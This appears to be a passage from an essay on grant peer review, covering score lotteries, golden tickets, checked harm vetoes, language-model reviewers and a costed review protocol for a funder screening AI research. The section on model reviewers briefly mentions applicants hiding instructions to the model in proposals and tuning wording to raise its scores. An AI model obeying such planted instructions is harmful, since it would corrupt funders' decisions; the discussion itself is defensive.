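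A lottery among projects with similar scores saves the time that panels spend arguing over tiny differences, and it gives unusual projects the same chance as familiar ones. It also gives funders a fair comparison, which they otherwise lack, between projects that won money and similar ones that didn't. It doesn't make the panel's scores more accurate.

The band of scores in which the funder draws lots should be narrow, since even noisy scores contain some information. It should also exclude projects with a serious unresolved warning about side effects. A modest, harmless project can have the same expected V as one that combines large benefits with a small chance of great harm. Drawing lots between them is reasonable only if the funder is satisfied that its estimate of that harm is about right.

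### Lone supporters and lone objectors

Some funders worry that averaging reviewers' scores leads panels to reject brilliant ideas that only one reviewer appreciates. A "golden ticket" lets each reviewer rescue one proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used golden tickets since 2017, and NSF has proposed trials.

Wang designed the study of rejected ICLR papers to test this idea, asking which of them a funder should pick if it could add 10% to the number of accepted papers. Papers with the best average scores ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than papers picked by lottery. Papers with one unusually keen supporter ranked 1.1 points lower than the lottery picks, a difference that could be due to chance. Selecting by average score outperformed selecting by a lone supporter by 7.75 points, with a 95% interval from 4.35 to 11.09.

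Lone supporters are common. Wang found that 53 of 239 unfunded proposals in a Swiss call had at least one reviewer whose vote was above the funding line, as one would expect if much of a single enthusiastic score is noise. However, no reviewer in the ICLR analysis had an actual golden ticket, and a reviewer with only one might use it based on knowledge that their score doesn't reflect. The analysis also compared average citations, whereas the argument for golden tickets is mostly about rare, exceptional successes.

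A veto for suspected harm, the reverse of a golden ticket, initially warrants the same scepticism because a single very low score is probably mostly noise too. Reviewers may also already give warnings too much weight. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, gave reviewers mock comments on proposals and found that risks predicted their scores more strongly than strengths did. When one NeurIPS committee flagged a paper for ethics review, the other usually didn't.

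But a veto differs from a golden ticket in two ways. Failing to stop a harmful project may do far more damage than losing a good one, so a fairly unreliable warning can still be worth acting on. A warning about side effects is also easier to verify than a reviewer's feeling that an idea is brilliant, because it usually includes a claim that other people can check, such as "this would let a company train on its users' conversations at a tenth of the cost".

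A hypothetical example shows how to handle such a warning. Five reviewers assess each of 1,000 proposals, of which 150 are capabilities research and the rest safety research. Each reviewer independently flags 40% of the capabilities projects and 5% of the safety projects. Under the last rule below, two more experts check every flagged proposal and together uphold 90% of the correct flags and 20% of the mistaken ones.

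| Rule | Capabilities projects missed | Safety projects wrongly stopped | Total cost if a miss counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag stops a project | 12 | 192 | 252 |
| Two flags stop it | 51 | 19 | 274 |
| Three flags stop it | 102 | 1 | 511 |
| One flag leads to a check | 25 | 38 | 163 |

An outright veto catches nearly all the capabilities projects but stops almost a quarter of the safety projects. A majority vote misses two-thirds of the capabilities projects. The check does better than either because it uses the lone reviewer's knowledge without letting that reviewer decide alone. These results are probably optimistic, since real reviewers' flags wouldn't be independent. The reviewers would all notice an obvious side effect and might all miss a subtle one.

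Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, propose a similar rule for conferences. Someone other than the reviewer would check any consequential criticism before it influences the decision, authors could contest it, and the record would show which influential reviews turned out to be poorly supported. They haven't tested the proposal, but it suits warnings of harm well. The checkers should consider only the claim about C. Otherwise a reviewer who thinks all AI progress is dangerous could hold up most of the programme.

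### Language models as reviewers

A language model could provide extra reviews at little cost. Sandström and Thelwall asked several models to score 142 of the Swedish fellowship proposals from 1994 that Wennerås and Wold made famous. The models are small enough for a funder to run on its own computers, which keeps proposals confidential, but they are much weaker than the best models available at the end of 2026.

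The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' average scores. The best model's correlation was 0.33, about 56% of the correlation between the human reviewers. That model was given only titles and summaries, so its scores may have reflected fashionable topics or confident prose more than the quality of the research plans.

The models also agreed more with one another (0.34 on average) than with the experts. If they share biases or errors that people don't have, five models will be less useful than five independent reviewers, and the Spearman–Brown formula will overestimate how much they improve reliability.

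More structured scoring may reduce noise. Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, broke a foundation's scoring guide into 228 small checks and had a model complete them with evidence from each application. They tested it on 35 applications from nonprofit organisations, none of which were research proposals. The model's agreement with 105 earlier human reviews had a kappa of 0.29 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.49). Its scores were also too high by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale.

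When the foundation's reviewers reassessed the applications, the system's kappa rose to 0.58, compared with 0.33 for a simpler system that asked about each criterion in a single prompt. But the reviewers had read the system's drafts before scoring, and not the simpler system's, which may have moved their scores towards the system's. The independent figure of 0.29 is therefore the better guide to how the system would do as an extra reviewer.

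Neither study tested models on judging capability side effects. Both compared models with human scores, which are a doubtful standard for anything people judge badly.

Applicants would also learn to write for the model. They can run a similar model on their own drafts and submit the version that scores highest. If trivial changes in wording make the score vary with a standard deviation of half a point, an applicant who tries 50 versions can expect the best to score about 1.1 points above the average without improving the research. Some applicants might also hide instructions to the model in the document. A funder could keep its prompts secret and strip out hidden text, but it would find it much harder to correct for wording chosen to raise the score.

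It would be safer to have a model look for facts than give scores, because reviewers can check what it finds. It could search for earlier versions of the method, list the kinds of company that might use it, and point out planned experiments that don't match the stated safety purpose. La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, is also cautious in how it uses a model. According to Sandström and Thelwall, it sends the proposals its model scores lowest to two human experts for quick reviews, and rejects a proposal at that stage only if both experts also think it weak.

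### A protocol a funder could run

Suppose a funder has 200 proposals and 40 reviewers. It could combine the more promising methods as follows.

1. The funder sets λ and the threshold for a warning. Reviewers spend an hour scoring finished projects as practice and comparing their answers with worked examples.
2. Three reviewers, chosen at random from those qualified, assess each proposal without conferring. Each estimates B, C and what would happen without the grant, and gives a probability that the project is capabilities research.
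3. Whenever a reviewer's probability exceeds the threshold, two new experts check the reasons, and the applicant can reply.
4. The 40 proposals nearest the funding line each get three more reviews, which raises their reliability from about 0.41 to 0.58 if *r* is 0.19.
5. Where reviewers disagree about a fact, they discuss it for 15 minutes and then revise their estimates in private.
6. The funder draws lots among proposals that are still too close to separate and have no unresolved warning.
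7. A second set of reviewers puts a random tenth of the proposals through steps 2 to 5 without knowing what the first set decided.

The reviewer time needed depends mainly on how long each review takes. The estimates below assume two hours for a full review and one hour for a check. They also assume that reviewers flag 50 proposals, roughly the number that three reviewers per proposal would flag at the rates in the earlier example.

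| Step | Calculation | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | 40 reviewers × 1 hour | 40 |
| Independent reviews | 200 proposals × 3 × 2 hours | 1,200 |
| Checks on warnings | 50 proposals × 2 × 1 hour | 100 |
| Extra reviews near the line | 40 proposals × 3 × 2 hours | 240 |
| Discussions | 30 proposals × 6 people × 15 minutes | 45 |
| Duplicate review | A tenth of the four rows above | about 160 |
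| Total | | about 1,785 |

The protocol takes roughly 9 hours per proposal, about 50% more than three independent reviews alone. Giving every proposal 12 reviews would take 4,800 hours in total. If a full review takes four hours instead of two, the protocol's total rises to about 3,370 hours. The extra work may still be small compared with what applicants do. Guthrie and colleagues estimate that applicants bear around 75% of the total burden of grant review, so increasing the other 25% by half would add about an eighth to the total.

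The duplicate reviews, at about 9% of the hours, are the only part of the protocol that would measure how often the funder's decisions depend on who reviews a proposal. The funder should choose proposals for duplicate review from all submissions, since Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, warn against judging a review system by its reliability on top proposals alone. Applicants shouldn't know that they have two panels, because some authors in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment put more effort into answering the friendlier one. If the panels disagree, the funder can average their scores to make the decision.

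Twenty duplicates in one year are too few to estimate the disagreement rate precisely. If the panels reach different decisions on five of them, the true rate could be from about 11% to 47%. After five similar rounds, with 25 disagreements in 100, the range would narrow to between 17% and 34%. Guthrie and colleagues cite one experiment in which two panels disagreed on 17% of funding decisions and another in which they disagreed on 31–35%.

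Warnings about capabilities are rarer, so measuring their reliability would take longer. If 15% of proposals are capabilities research, a year's duplicates will include about three of them. Several small funders could get an answer sooner by using the same form and pooling their results. They could also add old proposals with known side effects and count how many each panel catches. Funders would still need scored forecasts to check whether the estimates both panels agree on are correct.
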